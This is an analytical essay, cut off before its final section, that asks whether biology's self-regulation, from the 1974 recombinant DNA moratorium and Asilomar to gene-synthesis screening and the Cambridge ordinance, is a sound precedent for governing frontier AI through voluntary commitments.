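# Is synthetic biology's self-regulation a valid precedent for governing frontier AI?

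## How the two fields came to set their own rules

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems and organisms. It builds on the recombinant DNA methods of the 1970s, and since then the people doing the work have written many of the rules. Scientists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, and in 2009 the leading companies that make DNA to order agreed on how to screen orders and customers. Both are examples of self-regulation, in which a group writes rules and applies them to itself without being legally required to. A binding rule, by contrast, is enforced by a legal penalty or the loss of public money.

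Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also made voluntary safety promises. Whether biology's record is a valid precedent for these promises depends on what happened in each field, and describing that requires some terms.

### DNA made to order

DNA carries an organism's instructions as a sequence of four chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence, usually one that codes for a protein, and a genome is the whole sequence. Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different sources. Enzymes cut the DNA and leave ends that stick to other cut pieces, so a scientist can insert a fragment from one species into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The fragment then multiplies along with the bacterium. By 1974 researchers had done this with frog DNA.

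Synthetic biologists go beyond moving genes around to designing with them. In *New Directions* (2010), the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues described the difference as one of attitude, saying that conventional biologists want to explain the chemistry of living things, while synthetic biologists treat it as raw material. The line is not sharp, and the commission itself traced the field's first achievements to the gene-splicing of the 1970s.

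Gene synthesis providers are companies that make DNA or RNA to a customer's written sequence. As *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology described the trade around 2010, a customer types the sequence into a supplier's website and pays, perhaps by credit card. The company builds the strand, checks it, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and sends the result by express mail. About 50 companies then offered gene-length DNA, most of them in the United States, Germany and China.

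The same service raised fears about both biosafety, which guards against accidents with biological material, and biosecurity, which guards against its deliberate misuse. On biosafety, Patrick and Barton (2024) pointed out in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* that US laboratories have hundreds of incidents a year, most of them banal, such as a needle prick or a broken glass. They worry about the same kind of accident with an organism that spreads easily, or the release of an engineered organism whose effects nobody fully understands.

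Mail-order DNA matters most to the risk of misuse. Governments can restrict access to samples of a dangerous virus, but this offers less protection if someone can have the virus's genes made from a published sequence. Scientists had already rebuilt infectious viruses in the laboratory for research, poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, using skills that few people had. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, still lists wider access to DNA synthesis and automated laboratory tools among the developments that could make misuse more likely.

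Providers responded with two checks. In sequence screening, a company compares an ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins before making it. In customer screening, it checks who is ordering, for which institution and for what purpose. Blue Heron Biotechnology, an early adopter near Seattle, at first screened only customers, then added sequence screening after the anthrax letters of 2001. Its software flagged many orders that contained genes from pathogens. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the staff who followed up on these orders had found no customers with malicious intent, and nearly all the orders were for vaccine work or basic research. These findings are somewhat reassuring about Blue Heron's customers, but they don't show how many other people the checks deterred.

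### Biology, 1974 to 2010

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made the first recombinant DNA molecules in 1972 by joining DNA from a bacterial virus to DNA from a monkey virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the monkey virus's tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also commonly lives in the human gut. Berg had no plan to put them there, but he could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off. But by the summer of 1973, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had a gene for antibiotic resistance working inside *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy's president turned to Berg for advice.

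On 26 July 1974, the journal *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter whose eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories advised care, but not a pause, for experiments with animal DNA in general. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year.

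Some of the letter's signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, were leading the research that they proposed to slow down. The signatories had almost no data on harm, and wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine records that the whole field observed the pause, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The library is part of NIH, so this is close to an official account.

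The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the suspended work should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It outlined four grades of containment, from the ordinary good practice of a clinical laboratory up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower at the exit. It put most weight on biological barriers, meaning the use of bacteria and plasmids too feeble to survive or spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous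 pathogens. Berg and colleagues described the risk grades as interim and expected to move them up or down as evidence came in.

NIH turned this into federal guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976. According to NIH (1976), they applied from that day to the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. (Some histories give July; the biochemist Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, noted that the government's official gazette printed the text on 7 July.) The first version bound only research with NIH support, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and the agency's power over researchers came from its grant money.

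The DNA companies came to the question a generation later. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government require providers to screen their orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they feared that binding rules would impede research and handicap American suppliers against foreign ones. In the meantime the industry wrote two sets of rules of its own. On 3 November 2009 a mainly German association presented a code of conduct. Sixteen days later five larger firms, which disagreed with the association over who should control the technical details, launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with a separate protocol. The IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* puts the founders' share of world capacity at about 80 percent.

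The IGSC protocol has remained the shared voluntary standard. Under the original version, members agreed to screen every customer and the full sequence of every gene order, and to have a human expert review any sequence linked to disease. They would refuse orders for a complete virus or working toxin on the US government's control list, and report suspicious customers to the police. The US government published its draft guidance, which was also voluntary, on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC's launch.

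In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had built a bacterium's genome from chemicals and got it to work inside a cell of another species. The headlines were about the creation of life. President Obama gave his new bioethics commission six months to advise him, and it responded with the 2010 report. The commission thought the achievement was real but limited. The work had taken nearly 15 years and an estimated $40 million, and had needed a living cell to receive the genome.

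The commission called for *prudent vigilance*, meaning that synthetic biology should proceed without a moratorium while government and scientists continually reassess its risks and benefits. It also called for *regulatory parsimony*, or only as much oversight as justice, fairness, security and safety require. In support of parsimony, the commission argued that law is an imprecise tool in a field still taking shape. It cited the example of Congress, which in 2004 made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus but defined the virus so broadly that a strict reading might have covered production of the vaccine. The commission added that self-regulation gives a profession a moral sense of ownership of its rules. It saw no need for new agencies or new federal regulation "at this time", and recommended that government support a continued culture of self-regulation among researchers.

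The Presidential Commission on Bioethics preferred self-regulation to new law, but only conditionally. It assumed a large body of existing law on pathogens, exports, drugs and the environment. It asked for a first review of safety and security risks within 18 months, and said that if the review found serious unmanaged risks, the government should consider making some oversight mandatory for every researcher, regardless of who funded the work. The commission titled its press release *Presidential Commission on Bioethics Calls for Enhanced Federal Oversight* (2010).

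Critics focused on the permissive half of the commission's report. Fifty-eight environmental, public-interest and religious groups objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm is no reason to go ahead (BioEdge, *Synthetic biology report under fire*). In *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*, the commission's chair, the political scientist Amy Gutmann (2011), replied to commentators who had read the report as a free pass. She wrote that the commission had asked for closer coordination and monitoring by existing agencies, as well as public debate.

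### Frontier AI, 2023 and 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier labs, though their work happens on computers. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, or weights, using enormous quantities of data. It requires a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Companies that rent out compute are called compute providers. Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Others release open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot later withdraw.

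Writers on both fields look for a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that an activity depends on and where someone can therefore check it. They usually suggest DNA providers in biology and compute suppliers in AI. They often borrow the banking term know-your-customer (KYC) for checks on customers. Governments first required banks to carry out KYC, which means verifying customers' identity and reporting suspicious activity.

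The AI history is much shorter. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, for dangers including biological and cyber misuse. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks with governments and one another, and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed in September. No statute backed the commitments, and the companies said they intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

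The second set came out of a summit that the South Korean and British governments hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to state in it the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below that level, the company would not develop or deploy it.

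Some labs already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before Seoul. All three have since been revised, but they share a basic mechanism. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it as they improve. When a model reaches or nears the threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what the model will answer. Because the safeguards depend on what a model can do in tests, a weaker model from the same company may need none of them.

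The two fields also overlap in biological design tools, which are AI models that are trained on biological data and predict or generate proteins, DNA or RNA. Patrick and Barton give the example of ESM3, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. ESM3 was trained on more than 2.7 billion proteins and generates new ones in response to a prompt, much as a chatbot generates text.

### Who offers biology as a model

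Asilomar had served as a precedent before anyone applied it to AI. The 2010 commission noted that scientists and policy makers were already citing the 1975 meeting in debates about synthetic biology. The commission's chair, Gutmann, wrote that its ethical principles might serve for "all emerging technologies, including those already present and others that develop in the future". Prudent vigilance and regulatory parsimony both fall under those principles.

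People in AI have taken up the model more directly. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre itself and published the outcome as the Asilomar AI Principles. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, which the company said were loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Under those levels, more hazardous organisms require stricter containment.

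## What the argument from precedent claims

The argument reached American public radio in October 2026 with *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026). Fountain described the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does, for fear of being left behind. He reported that biologists had solved a similar problem at Asilomar by pausing their own race until they could put safety practices in place.

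Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Synthetic biology regulated itself.
2. Its self-regulation reduced risk.
3. The conditions that made this possible also hold for frontier AI.
4. So the same kind of governance can work for frontier AI.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and premise 3 is a comparison. A short version of the argument can omit premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. If biologists held back because of something peculiar to their field in the 1970s, their success is little evidence that self-regulation would work for AI companies.

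The conclusion might mean only that frontier labs can write rules for themselves and keep to them, or it might mean that such rules would be enough and governments could do without binding ones. Biology gives less support to the second, stronger reading, since even the 2010 bioethics commission took a large body of existing law for granted. Premise 1 has a similar weakness. The 1974 pause was plainly self-regulation, but NIH tied its 1976 guidelines to grant money, so scientists who could lose a grant were not following them entirely by choice.

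### What a clean record can show

Recombinant DNA has not caused the epidemics that people feared in 1974. This is the obvious evidence for premise 2, but we would also expect no epidemics if the hazard had been tiny all along, or if it was real and the world was lucky.

Fifty years without a disaster may be only weak evidence that the rules on recombinant DNA worked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without any rules the research would have had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of fifty years without one would then be 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If the rules removed the hazard completely, the chance would be 100 percent. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the rules removed the hazard or had no effect should, after fifty years without a disaster, put the probability that they worked at about 62 percent. That probability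 would be 51 percent if the original hazard were 0.1 percent a year, and 93 percent if it were 5 percent a year. So a clean record is good evidence for the rules only if disasters would otherwise have been frequent, and the signatories of the 1974 letter had almost no data on how frequent they would be.

The way writers define success can hide this problem. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. By that definition, rules against a danger that never existed would never count as a failure. Vermeer adds that many people regard the 1974 moratorium and Asilomar as a success. Scientists did keep to the pause, but that doesn't show that it reduced risk.

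We also can't rerun the 1970s without the rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. It lists the lack of a counterfactual as a limit of historical comparison, along with the fact that each history is a sample of one. Better evidence for premise 2 would be cases where the rules changed the outcome, such as an accident that containment kept inside a laboratory or a dangerous order that a DNA company refused. Investigators can also place test orders and count how many a company catches.

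### Precedent, analogy and lesson

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the earlier and later cases are the same in all relevant respects, and it often must do so even if it thinks the earlier court was wrong. In an analogy, the cases are only similar. Asilomar doesn't bind AI companies the way a higher court's decision binds a lower court. Biology's record can have at most what the encyclopedia calls theoretical authority, meaning that if the earlier decision was probably right and the facts are the same, the same decision is probably right again.

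A court can decline to follow a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts. Whether a difference matters depends largely on how broadly the court describes the earlier case. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a dead snail. That ruling might have applied only to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Asilomar has the same ambiguity. It could be a precedent for biologists who put off a few types of experiment, for researchers who live on public grants, or for anyone who develops a risky technology. Only the broadest description includes AI companies, and that description is the hardest to support from one episode.

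A *lesson* requires much less similarity. Hatz found that writers on AI use nuclear history to borrow concepts, to learn which policies failed, and to argue that bold proposals deserve consideration because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. It is also useful to learn when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI because the technologies differ. We can draw such lessons from biology's record even if premise 3 is false, but they would not establish that frontier AI can follow the same course.

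People can also draw different lessons from the same events. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) treats Asilomar as less instructive than the board of ordinary citizens, including a nurse and a nun, that weighed the safety of recombinant DNA research for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It uses that board as its model for AI.

### Which differences matter

DNA and software differ in many ways, so a long list of differences is not by itself an objection to the precedent. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to sort the features of two cases being compared, with terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* consists of the features the two cases share, and the *negative analogy* consists of the features that differ. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the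 new case, because nobody knows yet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out Hesse's conditions for a sound argument from analogy, two of which apply here. The shared features must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the result one hopes to carry over, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities were substantial, but he did not know which of them, if any, had helped to produce life on Earth.

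Hesse's critics object that what is essential depends on the argument one is making. A later philosopher, Paul Bartha, therefore starts with the mechanism. He first states how the familiar case produced its result, then asks whether the new case is known to lack any part of that mechanism. If it does, he calls the difference a *critical disanalogy*. For example, judges extended the ginger beer ruling to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, though a lift has little in common with a bottle of ginger beer. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects, whereas the drinker could not have seen the snail.

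Frontier AI and 1970s biology share alarmed scientists, open letters and a conference centre, but the conference centre presumably isn't why the biologists complied with their rules. One difference between the cases, and so part of the negative analogy, is that DNA is a physical substance and software is not. This is a critical disanalogy only if the biologists' rules worked through physical things, such as airlocks and weakened bacteria. How well tests can predict what an advanced AI model will do outside the laboratory belongs partly to the neutral analogy, the features not yet known to be shared or different, because testing methods are still changing.

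### Who corresponds to whom

Anyone sorting the similarities first has to decide which people or companies in AI correspond to which in biology. At least three choices are reasonable, and each leads to a different conclusion.

If the DNA researchers of 1974 correspond to AI researchers, the rule to copy is a pause on certain experiments, and the main similarity is that the people doing the work raised the alarm. Vermeer also lists private-sector leadership of development as a similarity, but this is doubtful for 1974, when NIH paid for most of the research. Berg could put off his own experiment, but a researcher at a frontier lab is an employee and may have no power to stop a training run. Vermeer notes that many people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal for a moratorium on some AI research promptly ignored it.

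Gene synthesis providers could instead correspond to frontier labs. Both sell a service that customers could misuse, and both can check for misuse, the provider by screening sequences and the lab by filtering its model's answers. The rule to copy would be a shared protocol like the IGSC's. But a provider that refuses an order loses one sale, whereas a lab that judges its new model too dangerous may have to withhold the product its business depends on. The provider also makes what a customer has designed, while a frontier lab develops the model itself and has to test it to find out what it can do.

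The result is different if gene synthesis providers correspond to compute providers. Both supply an input that someone else turns into something possibly dangerous. The frontier lab then corresponds to the customer who orders DNA. The rule to copy is that suppliers should screen their customers, so the lab would not be regulating itself. Hatz describes a line of research on controlling AI through its chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, but reports that hardware controls may lose much of their effect once someone has released a trained model's weights.

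An advocate has to compare frontier labs to the same group in every premise. Someone who takes the evidence of compliance from Asilomar's scientists, and the evidence that only a few firms need to agree from the DNA companies, is applying true claims about two different groups to the labs as if they described one.

### Genetic engineering beside other technologies

Vermeer's study is the more cautious kind of comparison, because it sets genetic engineering beside nuclear technology, the Internet and encryption products. He chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to borrow from the way governments and industries had handled them. He also wanted technologies that differed from one another. On the AI side he limited himself to generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or other content. He rated the four technologies on the characteristics that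 he thought most relevant to governance:

| Technology | Risks to safety or security | Dual use (civilian and military) | Hard for newcomers to compete | Physical assets that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

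Vermeer enters "No" for dual use, despite the field's obvious connection to biological weapons, because he is describing biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar. He explains this in a note to the table and adds that later changes in the technology and the threat make any lessons "quite nuanced". In another footnote, he separates recombinant DNA and the editing of human embryos from synthetic biology and its applications, including biological weapons, and justifies this by the international norm against such weapons.

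That footnote limits what Vermeer's study can support. His history of genetic engineering runs from the 1974 moratorium to the dispute over edited embryos, but it leaves out gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order and set up screening because of the danger of deliberate misuse. So people can cite the study on whether AI researchers resemble the scientists of 1974, but not on whether frontier labs or compute providers resemble gene synthesis companies.

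Vermeer contrasts the success of the DNA researchers of the 1970s with a later failure. In 2015, scientists called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to human embryos. Three years later, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos. His work breached Chinese regulations, and other researchers who knew about it had not stopped him. When scientists again called for a global moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues disagreed. Vermeer points out that the 1970s researchers were a small community arguing about technical safety. By the time of the embryo dispute, the community was larger, commercial interests were greater, and the argument was partly about ethics, where consensus is harder to reach. He sees no consensus on AI's risks like the one among the DNA researchers, and concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without one.

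Whether he favors genetic engineering as a model depends on how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to develop. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that someone can monitor, he thinks parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the Internet may be the better guide. The genetic engineering model may be useful if AI is dangerous but easy to develop, so that aggressive government controls would fail or do harm. In that case he would copy how trusted bodies, such as the National Academies, helped researchers agree on norms.

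Frontier AI doesn't fit that last description well at present, because training requires so much compute. Vermeer's table lists genetic engineering as having controllable physical assets, yet he recommends its model for a future in which AI hardware may have become impossible to control. The recommendation holds up if self-regulation in the 1970s worked mainly because of shared norms, but if it relied more on laboratory containment, AI would lack an essential part of the mechanism.

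### When private groups restrain themselves

A broader search for precedents gives some idea of how often self-regulation happens. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 fellowship project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, collected 20 leads from web searches, colleagues and the academic literature, above all a 2020 book by Stephen Maurer, who studies private standards. Loke spent one or two hours on each and rated it 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. The first and last counted double, which amounts to this formula:

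Score = (2 × private + harm to third parties + 2 × technology) / 5

An entirely private effort could therefore score 4.2 out of 5 even with the lowest rating for harm to outsiders, so the scores reflect the form of an effort more than the danger of the technology.

Using the scores and some intuition, Loke picked seven cases and then dropped one, on aviation law, for lack of information. The six that remained were:

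- physicists led by Leo Szilard, who tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany;
- the Asilomar conference;
- biology journals that tried to restrict publication of research open to misuse;
- the synthetic biology community;
- the companies that make DNA to order;
- the nanotechnology industry.

Loke judged Szilard's campaign and Asilomar the most successful, though this is disputable for Szilard. Hatz cites a detailed study in which Katja Grace found his success limited or ambiguous at best. Loke counted the synthetic biology community's own effort as a failure. This is a problem for premise 1, because it suggests that the best evidence of self-regulation comes from the recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s, before synthetic biology existed as a field.

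Five factors seemed to favour self-regulation. The risk was salient, as bioterrorism was after the anthrax letters of 2001. The government looked ready to act if the group did nothing. The field was small. Gatekeepers supported the effort, as when journals helped the scientists before Asilomar and large pharmaceutical companies pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders. Some eminent scientists also backed it, though they didn't have to be unanimous. Cohen and Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the Asilomar recommendations.

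Loke calls the threat of government action the *shadow of hierarchy*. A group has little reason to accept the cost and inconvenience of rules unless it expects a law. If it expects a badly designed one, its own rules seem less burdensome by comparison, particularly if good conduct might persuade legislators not to act. Loke says avoiding regulation by outsiders was a large motive for Asilomar. After 2001, new US laws on terrorism and an expert report on the misuse of biology suggested that more regulation might follow, and journals and DNA companies began writing rules. Szilard's campaign is an exception, since no threat of regulation seems to have prompted it.

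If this explanation is right, self-regulation in biology depended partly on the prospect of government action, and premise 3 would require frontier labs to face a similar prospect. Recent events leave it unclear whether they do. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to create bioweapons. President Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for inspection. Companies that wanted above all to keep the government out would hardly ask for a law. They may want one because it would also bind their rivals, which would fit Fountain's description of the race better than Loke's description of Asilomar.

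Loke acknowledges that the ratings were highly subjective, that the cases were few and mostly from biotechnology, and that the search for specific efforts probably missed industries where self-regulation grew up gradually. Loke had also meant to score two more features, conflicting interests and the complexity of the risk, but lacked the information. Both are prominent in frontier AI, where companies compete and experts disagree about the danger. Loke asks what makes self-regulation more likely to occur, but somebody tried it in all six cases. Without cases where nobody tried, the comparison can suggest why efforts succeed or fail, but it can't show what gets them started.

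A more recent pause in biology suggests that Loke's five factors might need two additions, commercial money and national rivalry. In December 2024 scientists, including some who had been working towards it, urged their colleagues never to create *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Natural immune defences might not recognise them. Mint's opinion piece, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, gives five reasons why the moratorium has held. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, the community was small, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no country had staked its competitive position on developing it first. Mint claims that all five were necessary, which one case cannot prove, but the last two are hard to ignore in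 AI.

### The conditions for premise 3

Put together, these comparisons suggest five conditions on which premise 3 depends:

- *Actors.* A small group can agree more easily, but the number that matters is how many people or companies could undo the others' restraint by staying out.
- *Cost of restraint.* Researchers in 1974 put off some experiments, and a DNA company turns away some orders. A frontier lab might have to delay its main product while competitors carry on.
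- *Chokepoints.* Rules are easier to enforce where the dangerous activity depends on a scarce input or service that someone can check, and where the activity can't easily continue without it.
- *Testable hazards.* Matching containment to risk, as Asilomar's participants did, requires some way to estimate the risk. A frontier lab needs tests that tell it which models are dangerous.
- *Speed.* The NIH guidelines came less than two years after the 1974 letter, and Asilomar's risk grades were interim. Provisional rules work only if the evidence arrives, and the rules change, before the technology has moved on.

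## Law, local government and research money behind the scientists' rules

Premise 1, that synthetic biology regulated itself, holds up well for the seven months between the 1974 letter and the end of the Asilomar conference. Little besides their colleagues' opinion held biologists back then. Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission in the 1990s, knew of no violation during those months.

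The purely voluntary phase ended on the day the scientists left Asilomar, when a new NIH committee adopted the draft statement they had agreed on as interim rules for federally funded research.

### From recommendation to grant condition

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned those rules into a system of approvals and penalties. NIH sent the text to more than 25,000 grant holders. Universities set up institutional biosafety committees, which had to approve most recombinant DNA experiments before they began. Researchers filed a memorandum of understanding and agreement with NIH. If they broke the rules, NIH could suspend a grant, attach conditions to it or end it. The National Science Foundation also made the guidelines a condition of its grants, as the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) noted in a case about experiments allegedly done without a committee's approval.

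By 1980 the conditions on NIH grants covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support, including experiments funded by others. Universities that could lose NIH grants therefore had a reason to police everyone doing this research on their campuses.

NIH used this power against Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee to approve an experimental treatment for patients with sickle cell disease, and a year later the committee had still not decided. In July 1980, without permission from UCLA or NIH, he put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The Israeli review committee had approved a version of the experiment without recombinant genes, and had asked UCLA and NIH whether the American guidelines applied to it.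 Cline later said that recombinant genes made success more likely and added no risk for the patients.

An NIH committee found that Cline had broken both the DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH withheld $162,283 in continuing support for one grant and put conditions on others. According to Cook-Deegan, Cline also resigned as chair of his department, lost several grants early, and for three years had to include the investigators' report with new proposals. Cline appealed, arguing mainly that the punishment was too harsh. In August 1982 the federal Departmental Appeals Board upheld the punishment (*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, 1982).

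The withheld grant was for experiments on mice, and Cline's application for it had proposed no recombinant DNA research. He had paid for the work abroad partly with non-federal money that UCLA administered. So a researcher could lose public money for one project because of what he did in another. The case is not a pure test of the DNA guidelines, though, because Cline also breached the patients' protections, and Cook-Deegan considers that breach much more significant.

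Two earlier cases suggest that NIH often couldn't tell what was happening in laboratories. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently hadn't understood the difference, and a colleague made the same mistake with another gene. His laboratory discussed the problem in February, and on 19 March he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. The breach became public only on 30 September, when a reporter described it in *Science*. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on their findings.

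Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist, had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines and thought the dangers were imaginary. In late 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments. NIH stopped him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA but let him use it for other research, according to a newspaper report from that December, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From...* (1977). The restriction lasted five months, until investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules all along and that the problem was confused paperwork.

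A journalist exposed one case and an advocacy group exposed the other. NIH's own oversight office admitted it was "desperately understaffed". The small number of known breaches may mean that scientists complied willingly or that nobody was looking closely. Outsiders could ask about Thomas's file only because a public agency was supposed to have one.

### Companies outside the guidelines

None of this bound a company that took no federal money. Officials saw the gap early, and the administration proposed a bill that would have made researchers register their projects before starting, whether public or private money paid for them. Norman Latker, a lawyer at the government department that included NIH, circulated the bill to university patent managers and explained this requirement in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. Members of Congress introduced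 sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years, but Congress passed none of them. Cook-Deegan writes that in March 1977 people assumed there would be a law and were arguing about what it would say.

NIH could only invite companies to follow its guidelines, which it formally did in 1980. A company that ignored the invitation had no grant to lose, and NIH had no file on it that outsiders could request. This part of the record most resembles frontier AI, but it also has the least evidence of compliance. Early biotechnology firms caused no known epidemic, but that is weak evidence for the same reason as any clean record. The firms also faced outside pressure, because as long as Congress was considering a law, they had a reason to behave as if they were already under one.

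### Cambridge writes its own law

Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA in June 1976, on the same evening that federal officials announced the NIH guidelines. Biologists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both in Cambridge, wanted to do this research in the city. Vellucci said at the hearing that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake".

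The city handed the question to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, the citizens' panel that Observer prefers to Asilomar as a model for AI. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, the board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments to people with no scientific training, and on others the board staged debates between supporters of rival safety rules. If the board couldn't produce rules that the city council would accept, Cambridge might ban the research.

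The board decided that the work could go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH's. It asked for a five-person Cambridge Biohazards Committee and regular laboratory inspections. In early February 1977 the council voted unanimously for an ordinance and lifted its interim moratorium. Several other university towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, held similar debates. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that none simply adopted the scientists' recommendations.

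Cambridge's ordinance applied to experiments in the city regardless of who funded them, so the city, unlike NIH, could regulate a start-up as easily as a Harvard laboratory. Biotechnology companies still came, in such numbers that the city was nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit the ordinance, because it settled the rules and helped win the public's trust.

That may be right, but Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and companies that grow out of university laboratories tend to stay near them. Showing that the ordinance attracted industry would require comparing Cambridge with places that had similar universities but no ordinance. The history does support the more modest claim that strict local rules and months of argument with the public did not drive the industry away. This should at least somewhat reassure people who fear that any binding rule on AI will send companies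 elsewhere.

### A licence to hold dangerous pathogens

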